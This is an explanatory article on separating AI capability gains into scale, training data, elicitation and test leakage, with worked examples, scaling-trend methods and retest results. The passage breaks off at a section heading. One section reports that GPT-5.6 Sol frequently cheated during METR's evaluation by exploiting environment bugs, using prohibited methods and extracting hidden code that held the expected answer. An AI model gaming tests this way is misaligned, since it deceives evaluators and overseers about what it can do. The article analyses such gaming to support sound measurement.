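# Attributing an AI capability gain to scale, elicitation, training data or leakage

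## What it means to say what caused a gain

A capability gain is an increase in what an AI system can do, which people usually notice as a higher score on a test that earlier systems failed. Attributing the gain means saying how much of it each cause produced. The usual candidates are scale (a larger training run), training data that suits the task, elicitation (better ways of getting a trained model to show what it can do) and leakage (test questions appearing in the training data). Attribution helps people predict the next system from the last one, because a larger training run may well extend a gain that came from scale, whereas a higher score that came from leaked questions may reflect no new ability at all.

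In an invented example, a test consists of 100 university physics problems. A language model from 2024 solves 12 of them, and the same company's model from 2026 solves 71. Between the two, the company increased the computation for its main training run 70-fold, added physics textbooks and a newer crawl of the web to the training text, and then trained the model further on problems with checkable answers. The testers also changed their method. In 2024 they asked for only the answer and gave the model one attempt at each problem. In 2026 they asked for step-by-step working, gave the model a Python interpreter, let it try each problem eight times and counted its most frequent answer. Any of these changes could have raised the score, and the two scores alone are not enough to divide the 59-point gain among them.

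### From training run to test score

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pre-training, the first and usually the largest training run, goes through trillions of tokens of general text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable.

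Scale enters at this stage. Researchers measure it mainly in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, and they estimate the total with a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six counts roughly two operations per parameter to predict each token and four more to compute how to adjust that parameter. If the 2024 model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, its pre-training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. A successor with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the 70-fold increase in the example. The amount of text already counts as scale, so "training data" as a separate cause means what the text contains, such as how much of it is physics and whether it includes worked solutions in the style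 of the test.

The next stage is post-training. Developers fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, and often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model grades them, and training makes highly graded answers more probable. Training data therefore enters at this stage too, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name, describes capability improvements as coming increasingly from post-training. Leakage can happen at either stage. The web crawl may pick up a page where somebody posted the 100 problems with their solutions, or a fine-tuning set that the company bought may contain a close copy of a problem.

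After that the parameters stay fixed. A tester supplies a prompt, and software draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because this sampling is random, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Most elicitation happens at this stage, when the model is being used. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sort the techniques that raise a model's performance after its initial training into tools, prompting, scaffolding, methods for choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the parameters, so their list covers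 both elicitation and training data.

Better training algorithms are a familiar source of progress that fits none of the four headings. They produce a more capable model from the same compute and the same text. A comparison that controls only for compute will mix their effect with that of everything else that improved.

### The score with a factor minus the score without it

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the definition of an effect that attribution needs, in a framework that he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. Let u be a single unit, such as a person, a plot of land or an AI model. Let t be a treatment and c the alternative to it. Y_t(u) is the outcome that the unit would show under t, and Y_c(u) the outcome that the same unit would show under c. The effect of t on u is the difference:

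Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

A factor's effect on a test score is the score with the factor minus the score without it, with everything else the same. If the 2026 model solves 71 problems with the Python interpreter and would solve 60 without it, the interpreter adds 11 points to that model's score under that prompt and number of attempts.

Holland argues that an effect is always relative to some other cause. For example, a training run "without the physics textbooks" could be shorter by that many tokens, or it could be the same length with ordinary web text in their place. The two runs might well end in different scores, so a claim about what the textbooks contributed is incomplete until someone states what, if anything, would have replaced them.

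Nobody can observe the same unit's outcome both with and without a treatment, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test. The score the same child would have earned on the standard programme can't be observed. Even when someone flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on, saying what the switch did requires assuming that the lamp was not already flickering by itself.

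If a model's parameters are fixed, testers can estimate how much a code interpreter helps by running the model with and without it. The first run leaves the parameters unchanged for the second. Because sampling is random, testers average the results over many attempts. They must also assume that the company has not quietly replaced the model behind its online service between the two runs.

Pre-training looks more like the school year, except that a developer can return to the same starting parameters and train again on different text. But a company that has just paid for a frontier-size run has little reason to pay for a second one just to learn what the training text contributed. Outsiders face further obstacles. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that the pre-training data of most recent models is not public,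 and that retraining all the models in a comparison on equal data and compute would be infeasible and far too expensive. For a commercial model, then, the public normally gets only one of the two scores that the definition requires.

Holland describes two ways around the missing score. One is to assume that units stay the same from one measurement to the next, as the tester does with a frozen model. The other is to estimate an average effect over many units instead of the effect on one. For example, researchers could train a number of small models, add the textbooks to the training text of a random half, and compare the two groups. Both ways rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. With small models, the awkward assumption is that textbooks have the same effect on a model of 70 billion parameters as on one of 1 billion.

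Holland separates the effects of causes from the causes of effects, and recommends starting with the effects of causes because statistics can measure them. An experiment can measure how much the interpreter adds, for example, which is the effect of a cause. Readers of a product announcement usually want to know the cause of an effect, such as why the score rose from 12 to 71. Answering that question requires combining measured effects, which need not add up to 59 because factors can interact. The interpreter might add 11 points to the newer model and only 2 to the older one.

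### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

A confounder is something that changed together with the suspected cause and could itself explain the gain. In the physics example, each change confounds the others. Someone who credits the larger training run has to account for the new text, the new post-training and the new test conditions, which all came in the same two years.

Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors draw the problem as a small causal diagram. The date of training influences how much compute a model gets and how much its developers train on data that resembles the test. Date, compute and test-like data all influence the score, and compute may also influence the amount of test-like data, because a larger corpus is likely to contain more of it. Comparing old and new models that used equal compute removes the path from date to score through compute but leaves the path through test-like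 data, so a difference that looks like better use of compute may come from test-like data. Adding more pairs of old and new models in which compute and data rose together would narrow the error bars without resolving this ambiguity.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider the amount of test-like training data unobservable, partly because developers do not say what they trained on and partly because it is unclear which practices should count. If so, the obvious remedy of measuring that data and adjusting for it is unavailable.

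A controlled comparison removes a confounder by varying one factor and holding the others fixed. The most common form is an ablation, in which the experimenter removes or changes one component and measures how the score changes. This can be hard for outside researchers to arrange, because companies offer coding agents as a bundle of a model and a harness, the software around the model. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) note in *BAITBENCH* that their own set-up necessarily confounds the two, because it runs each agent in its native harness. A difference between two such agents could come from the model, the harness or the fit between them.

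### Cases that fall under two headings

Fine-tuning is the most common of these. Davidson and colleagues describe it as additional training after pre-training, "often to elicit specific skills and tendencies from the model". On that description, fine-tuning brings out something the model already has. Two hundred examples of how to lay out an answer probably do little more than that, but two hundred thousand worked physics solutions may well teach the model physics. Nobody has a sharp line between eliciting a skill and teaching it, but a rough check is whether a good prompt could have produced the same score before fine-tuning. If so, the gain is better described as elicitation. Otherwise, the new data deserves at least part of the credit, although the testers may not have found the right prompt.

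Training on the test task lies between using ordinary data and leakage. It means training on data that resembles a test's task or format but doesn't include its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who introduced the term, include mixing instructions and question-answering templates into pre-training text. They also include a less visible practice, in which developers try several mixtures of text and keep whichever gives the best benchmark scores. They say that training on the test task "is not a malpractice". A company that wants its model to solve physics problems has good reason to train it on physics problems. But two models are hard to compare when only one was trained this way.

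Whether training counts as legitimate practice for a test is a matter of degree, and depends on how closely the training tasks resemble the test tasks. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for agents that are supposed to learn from experience, puts five training tasks and five test tasks into one shared business environment. Its designers reason that if the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure the test requires, improvement may reflect reuse of a template. If the two groups have nothing in common, a lack of improvement proves nothing, because there was nothing useful to learn. They therefore spread individual rules over the training tasks and recombine them in the test tasks. The most extreme overlap is reuse or close paraphrase of the test problems, which, according to *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), can make capability gains difficult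 to tell from memorisation. Training items may also match a test item in content while sharing none of its wording, which is called soft contamination.

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Davidson et al. class learning from a teacher model as a data technique, which is accurate for the student, but training the teacher also took computation. If the physics company had fine-tuned its 2026 model on solutions written by a competitor's larger model, the company's own FLOP count would understate the computation behind the result, because it would leave out what the competitor used to train the teacher. "Data" would then be a correct answer about the student, and "scale" would be a correct answer about the teacher.

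### Whether the gain is real, and where it came from

Arguments about what caused a gain are often disagreements about whether the model can do anything new. The two questions need separate evidence. For the purposes of a test, an ability is real if it carries over to new problems.

To find out, a physicist could write 100 fresh problems after both models have finished training. If the 2026 model solved 68 of them and the 2024 model solved 11, almost the whole gain would carry over to the new problems, but the result wouldn't show how much of the gain came from compute, textbooks or the Python interpreter. If the newer model solved only 30, leakage or very narrow practice would become a serious possibility. The new set may simply be harder, though, which physics students could check by taking both sets. Prasad and colleagues build the same test into machine-learning tasks for AI agents. They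 plant a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but is absent from a hidden one, and use the gap between the two scores to judge whether an improvement is genuine.

A test can influence a model even if none of its problems appear in the training text. A developer who scores fifty candidate versions on the same 100 problems and releases the best one has used the test to choose the model. Part of that version's lead will come from luck on those particular problems, so the lead will shrink on new ones.

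Knowing whether a gain came from scale, training data, elicitation or leakage often doesn't settle whether the gain is real. Leaked questions can sit in the training text without changing a single answer. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) therefore separates whether a model saw test material from how much that exposure changed its score, and notes that a model that reproduces material word for word might still have been able to reach the answer unaided. Scale can also cause a gain that disappears on new problems. Larger models memorise more of their training text, as Singh notes from earlier work, so a larger run can raise a score by making better use of leaked questions.

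Gains also carry over to different degrees. Training a model on multiple-choice physics questions may improve its answers to new ones without making it any better at designing an experiment for a student. Anyone who claims that a gain is real should say how much the tasks used to check it differ from the original test.

Each kind of evidence answers a fairly narrow question.

| Evidence | Question it can answer |
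|---|---|
| Scores on new or rewritten problems | Does the gain carry over beyond the original test? |
| Comparison of released models with a fitted trend | Is the score higher than the model's training compute would predict? |
| The same task training for every model before the test | Does one model's lead persist once all have had the same practice? |
| Ablation of prompt, tools or attempts on a fixed model | How much does the way of using this model add to its score? |
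| Controlled training runs with and without certain data | What does that data do to the score, at the size of model tested? |
| Contamination audit | Did test questions, or close copies of them, occur in the training data? |
| Evidence of distillation | Did the model learn from another model's outputs? |

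## Checking that there is a gain to explain

The first step in dividing a gain among causes is to check that the score rose by more than luck would explain and that both scores measure the same thing. In the physics example, 12 and 71 correct answers out of 100 are too far apart to be luck. But many published gains are only a few points, and they often come from much shorter tests.

### How far luck moves a score

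Suppose a test contains n questions from a large pool, and the model would answer a share p of the whole pool correctly. The standard error, which is the typical distance between its score on one such test and p, is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 30 questions and p = 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.091, or about 9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so a model that scores 50% on such a test might have a true accuracy anywhere from 32% to 68%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. When two models take separate 30-question tests, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points. It is usually smaller if both take the same questions, because a set that happens to be hard lowers both scores.

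The formula combines luck in which questions the test contains with luck in which tokens the model draws. Running the same questions again with another seed (the number that starts the random draws) changes only the tokens, and averaging repeated attempts reduces that variation. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on a self-training method, averages 32 attempts at each of 30 competition problems and reports a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.2 points in this average across three seeds. The score is precise for those 30 problems, but the model could still do noticeably better or worse on another 30.

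The scores of AI agents, which work through many steps with tools, also vary between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each configuration. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, did not remove the variation, because rounding and parallel processing can still change which of two close candidates ranks first. A 2-point gain based on one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

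### Retesting the reasoning models

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) examines how much of the reported progress in mathematical reasoning remains after careful retesting. The researchers first tested nine openly available models under different conditions. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has 30 problems from an American school competition, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

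Accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points across 20 seeds. Changing the temperature also shifted it by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, shifted it by up to 8. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions scored lower when tested without their prompt template. Hardware differences across five computer clusters changed one small model's score by up to 8 points. Two evaluation programs gave identical scores for one model but 22.2% and 17.7% for another, although with three seeds each, chance may account for part of that gap.

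The researchers then retested published models under common conditions, with settings tuned for each model and ten seeds for AIME. The table shows nine models that other groups trained with reinforcement learning, all starting from the same small model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its larger R1. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation over ten runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
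|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| L1-Exact | 24.4 ± 3.3 | 22.3 ± 4.2 |
| L1-Max | 27.7 ± 4.2 | 21.0 ± 5.0 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

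On AIME 2024, six of the nine retested models score within one standard deviation of the starting model's average, and all nine within two. The two L1 models are a special case because their developers were training them to give shorter answers. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests including AIME, but gains on AIME 2024 were only 0.2 to 2.6 points in the retest. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests.

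Their summary chart even places every gain within the starting model's spread. That is a fair warning about single runs, but too strict a test for averages of ten runs. The standard error is about 2.6 points for DeepScaleR's 8.3-point lead and about 2.0 for FastCuRL's 7.6-point lead, so seed luck is unlikely to explain either lead on these 30 problems. However, FastCuRL's lead shrank to 4.7 points on the 2025 problems.

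Some gains from reinforcement learning remained in the retest. It often clearly improved base models, which had not been through instruction tuning. LIMR, for example, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 20.7% to 30.7% on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, however, it scored 7.8% against the base model's 8.7%, a pattern the researchers attribute to overfitting. Gains from supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from larger models carried over better to the 2025 problems. OpenThinker scored about 18 points higher than its instruction-tuned starting model on each year's problems.

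### When the claim is about a training method

All of these retests measure finished models. Attribution usually concerns the method that produced them, and the same method produces a different model when the training seed changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated one fine-tuning recipe and changed only the seed, which set some starting parameters and the order of the examples. The resulting variation was roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error that the researchers quote for their 1,000-question test.

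The number of training runs needed for each method follows from a standard formula:

runs per method = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between training runs and Δ is the true gain. The values z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. If σ is 5 points, detecting a 3-point gain takes 44 runs of each method and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the same figure for a 2-point gain. Some methods vary much less between runs. The self-training paper with the 32-attempt averages reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three training runs, so a σ taken from someone else's experiment is not much use.

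### Answers that the scoring program missed

Averaging over seeds does not remove an error that favours the same model every time. Scoring usually relies on a program called an answer extractor to find the final answer in a model's text, and the extractor may look in only one place. To follow up the question of how much reinforcement learning adds, Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, scored the same stored outputs twice, once with extractors copied from public code and once with an extractor that also recognises answers stated in ordinary text.

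The models had trained on mathematics, and Lyu tested them on general multiple-choice questions. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain from reinforcement learning was 22.5 points with the public extractors but 4.0 with Lyu's extractor. Pooled over all the comparisons, an estimated 82% of the apparent gain came from the format of the answer, or 77% when language models read the responses in place of Lyu's extractor. The original models had often written something like "The correct answer is B", while the trained models more often put the B in the box where the public extractors looked first.

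Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to tests that the extractors' developers don't use them for, so the 82% figure can't be used to discount published scores. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models from another training recipe, format accounted for almost none of the gain.

Understating the starting score exaggerates a gain, just as inflating the final score does. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) checked seven papers that claimed gains from reinforcement learning and found that the papers' scores for the original models were much lower than those reported earlier.

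### Scoring rules that create a jump

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and an answer counts only when every step is right. If the steps succeed independently, the score is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power. An 8-point improvement in per-step accuracy, from 90% to 98%, then increases the score by 47 points, from 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% to 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this argument to explain "emergent abilities", which seem to be absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. The paper rescored the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 family to arithmetic problems by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, and the sudden jump became a smooth rise. When tested on more problems, small models that had seemed unable to do the task scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection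 of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

Their argument explains why a gain looks sudden, but the gain is real. A model whose per-step accuracy rises from 90% to 98% makes a fifth as many errors, and that improvement still needs an explanation. For a user who needs all ten steps right, the 82% success rate on the whole task is also more useful than the 98% per-step accuracy.

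Later work has found jumps that remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance still began to rise at a particular level of pre-training loss when it was scored by the probability of the correct choice. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small models of five sizes, with ten training seeds for each. On simple tasks such as repeating a pattern, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply at a point in training that varied with the seed. Larger models made this jump earlier on average, and some of the smallest never made it. A researcher who compares one small model with one large one can therefore mistake a lucky seed for an effect of scale. *Understanding AI from the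 Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that emergent jumps gradually disappear as models train on the test task.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, and a gain of unknown size

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

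METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), with the interval so wide because no data remain for several of the informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The gain over that model could therefore be anywhere from nothing to more than twentyfold, depending on how cheating is counted.

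None of the three treatments is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. That may well be right, but because the judgement relies partly on the trend, it is not independent evidence that Sol follows it.

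The earlier model's figure was also uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further METR update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Those tasks should help estimate the upper bound, but they won't settle how to count cheating.

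### Revised tests under an old name

If the key had wrong answers for eight of the 100 physics problems, correcting it could raise a good model's score by up to eight points without any change to the model. Revisions to real tests can be larger. In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and it changed the definition or the human time estimate of 53 others. An old model's result on the first suite is therefore not a sound baseline for a new model's result on the second. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on version 2 of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so the fair comparison is with older models' scores on that version.

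### Checks to make before looking for causes

- Calculate the standard error of the difference from the number of questions and the number of runs.
- If the claim is about a training method, find out how many times the researchers trained with it and how much the results varied.
- Make sure both models took the same version of the test, with the same token limit and with prompts and decoding settings that suit each of them.
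- Compare the starting model's score with what other testers have reported for it.
- Rescore the stored outputs with a second answer extractor, and with a rule that gives partial credit.
- Look for cheating, and calculate the gain with those attempts as failures and again as successes.

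## Comparing released models with the scaling trend

Once a gain has passed those checks, researchers can start looking for its cause by comparing the model with others. They fit a trend of test scores against training compute for many released models and use it to predict the score for any amount of compute. A model's residual is its actual score minus the predicted one. A large positive residual means that the compute figure alone does not account for the score. The comparison requires no training runs, so outsiders can make it for any model whose scores and compute they know.

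### From training loss to test scores

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. The original laws concern the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. One common form is:

L(C) = c / C^γ + h

Here C is the training compute, and c, γ and h are constants. As C grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches h. A developer can estimate the constants by training several small models, then forecast the loss of a larger one.

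A test score needs a different curve because it can't go above 100%. Researchers usually convert the score p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. They then fit a straight line:

logit(p) = a + b × log C

On a plot of percentages, this line becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top.

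Researchers disagree about how well such curves describe single tests. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) concludes that benchmark accuracy scales predictably with training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. Over 66 tasks, logistic scaling laws missed the true accuracy by 3.56 points on average. A gap of three or four points between a model's score and the curve is therefore no reason to look for a special cause.

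### A trend that covers many model families

The constants a and b differ between model families, the sets of models a developer trains at different sizes with the same recipe. Meta's Llama 2, for example, comes in only three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), which is too few for a reliable curve. Pooling families gives more points, but some developers get far more out of the same compute than others. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier work on benchmark scores for overlooking these differences.

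In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) added a step between compute and the target score. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and a few other skills. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the rest, so much of the information in the eight scores is redundant.

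Principal component analysis removes the repetition. It finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all eight tests, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation among the models, and the first three together account for about 97%. The second component mainly reflects mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming.

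Each model m now has three component scores, S_m, in place of eight test scores. Within a family f, they follow log compute in roughly a straight line:

S_m ≈ θ_f × log C_m + ν_f

The slope θ_f and the starting level ν_f describe how efficiently that family's recipe turns compute into ability. For the first component, the line explains more than 90% of the variation within each family. The last step is a logistic link from the components to the score p_m on the target task:

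logit(p_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

The weights β and the constant α are the same for every family, so models from all 21 families help to estimate them. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the ordinary scaling law for a single family.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. In the standard set-up, they fitted it to the 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 and predicted the other 30. On four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, the component scores gave much better predictions than training compute did. The team also published forecasts in May 2024, checked them that September against 20 newer models, and found them accurate on these tasks.

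They used the same approach to predict gains from prompting. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, they fitted one curve to scores with ordinary prompts and another to scores with chain-of-thought prompts, which contain worked reasoning. The curves fitted to weaker models predicted stronger models' scores with both kinds of prompt, and therefore the size of the gain. An elicitation gain can thus follow its own trend as models improve.

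The best-known prediction is of GPT-4's scores on agent benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on two such benchmarks, which left GPT-4 and Claude 2 as the test cases on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. A trend fitted to the remaining models, which scored much lower, predicted the held-out scores accurately. The result is impressive, but the test was very small. It is also little evidence about scale, because GPT-4's compute was not public and the prediction used its scores on ordinary benchmarks instead. The result shows that GPT-4's agent scores were in line with its other abilities, but not what produced those abilities.

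### Reading one residual

Suppose a compute trend predicts a score of 40% for a new model, and the model scores 62%. The predicted logit is ln(0.40/0.60) ≈ −0.41 and the actual one is ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49, so the residual is about 0.9. The logit scale is useful because a percentage point is harder to gain near the top of a test. For a model predicted to score 90%, the same residual would correspond to an actual score of only about 96%.

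On a test of 100 questions, the standard error of the 62% score is about 0.2 on the logit scale, so luck with the questions would not explain the gap. Whether the gap is unusual depends on how far models normally lie from the trend. For comparison, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits a trend to 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The trend also adjusts for the developer and for three release periods.

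In this trend, ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the logit, so a residual of 0.9 is equivalent to about a 14-fold increase in compute. Among the main developers' models, those at the 90th percentile of residuals used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If the residuals follow a bell curve, that spread implies a standard deviation of about 0.5. About one model in 30 would then have a residual of 0.9 or more, or about four of the 122 models from the main developers in the sample. A residual of this size deserves investigation, but it isn't evidence of anything improper.

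Mertens and colleagues call the residual "model technical efficiency" and suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as likely reasons for it. But training on leaked MMLU-Pro questions would raise a model's residual in the same way. Other possible causes include better training data, distillation and an underestimate of compute.

Checking the model's scores on other tests, as Ruan and colleagues did for GPT-4, can narrow down the possible causes. The table shows where the score would typically fall for each cause.

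| Possible cause | Compared with the compute trend | Compared with the model's other test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Better general data or post-training | Above | As expected |
| Training on tasks that resemble this test | Above | Above |
| Leaked questions from this test | Above | Above |
| Leaked questions from many tests | Above | Close to expected |
| Distillation from a stronger model | Above | Usually as expected |
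| Compute estimate too low | Above | As expected |
| Tools or extra attempts on this test only | Above | Above |

If the model also scores higher than expected for its compute on every other test, leakage of this one test is a poor explanation. If only this score is high, the tester still can't tell whether the questions leaked or the model was legitimately trained on similar tasks.

Microsoft's Phi models score far above other models with the same training compute. Ruan and colleagues think this is probably because the training figure leaves out the compute used to generate Phi's synthetic training text. A distilled model's figure also leaves out its teacher's compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft uses compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers do, and uncounted compute may well explain part of that advantage.

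How much a residual matters also depends on which models are being compared. In the 809-model sample, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance, while 47% is specific to individual models. But the best model of the last period, GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best model of the first, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. By the fitted slope, that difference in compute corresponds to a difference of about 2.9 on the logit scale, far more than a typical residual. When two models used similar compute, almost all of the difference in their scores has to come from something other than compute.

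### The best scores at each level of compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate a boundary, the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute do not exceed. A trend through the average model would instead mix well-trained models with poorly trained ones. Most of their data comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that closed in March 2025. They assigned each post-trained model the pre-training compute of its base model.

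Their boundary is a sigmoid in z, the base-10 logarithm of compute:

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + bz)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, so the boundary rises from y₀ towards y₀ + L. The fitting procedure adds a penalty of 0.98 for each unit a model lies above the boundary and 0.02 for each unit it lies below, so the total penalty is lowest when about 2% of the models lie above the boundary.

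The researchers avoided the single best score because it tends to rise as people train more models, even if nobody's methods improve. A single outlier can also distort it. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of hard language tasks and 48% on hard mathematics problems. The next-best models from the same base scored 36% and 8%. All of these models started from the same pre-training run, so its scale can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues add that several groups usually reproduce a broadly useful improvement, whereas an isolated jump may reflect leakage or overfitting to the benchmark. They did not investigate what caused the jump in this case.

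To see whether the boundary moves over time, they divided the leaderboard's models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, using only levels of compute that occurred in both.

| Test | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change between periods |
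|---|---|---|
| BBH (hard language tasks) | 70% | Stable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 56% | Stable |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Some movement |
| MATH Lvl 5 (hard mathematics) | 54% | Clear upward movement |

"Stable" here means that the share of new models below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. This standard is looser than it sounds, because a share of 96% would mean that twice as many models as expected lie above the boundary. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it would barely change if the boundary were far too high. Zhang and colleagues also used a second measure of error, which stayed steady on the four stable tests. They then tested about 2,400 more models released up to March 2026, and the old boundaries mostly held except in mathematics.

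The boundary moved in mathematics, which means that developers found ways to get higher scores from the same pre-training compute. The gain most likely came from post-training. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval, so post-training raised scores most on the two tests where the boundary moved. It is still unclear whether post-training taught the models general mathematics, the format of the test or some of the answers.

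The gains look larger when model size is held constant instead of compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Lvl 5 over the whole period of their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. But newer models of the same size may have trained on many more tokens, so some of this increase could still come from scale.

### Testing for inflated scores on AIME 2025

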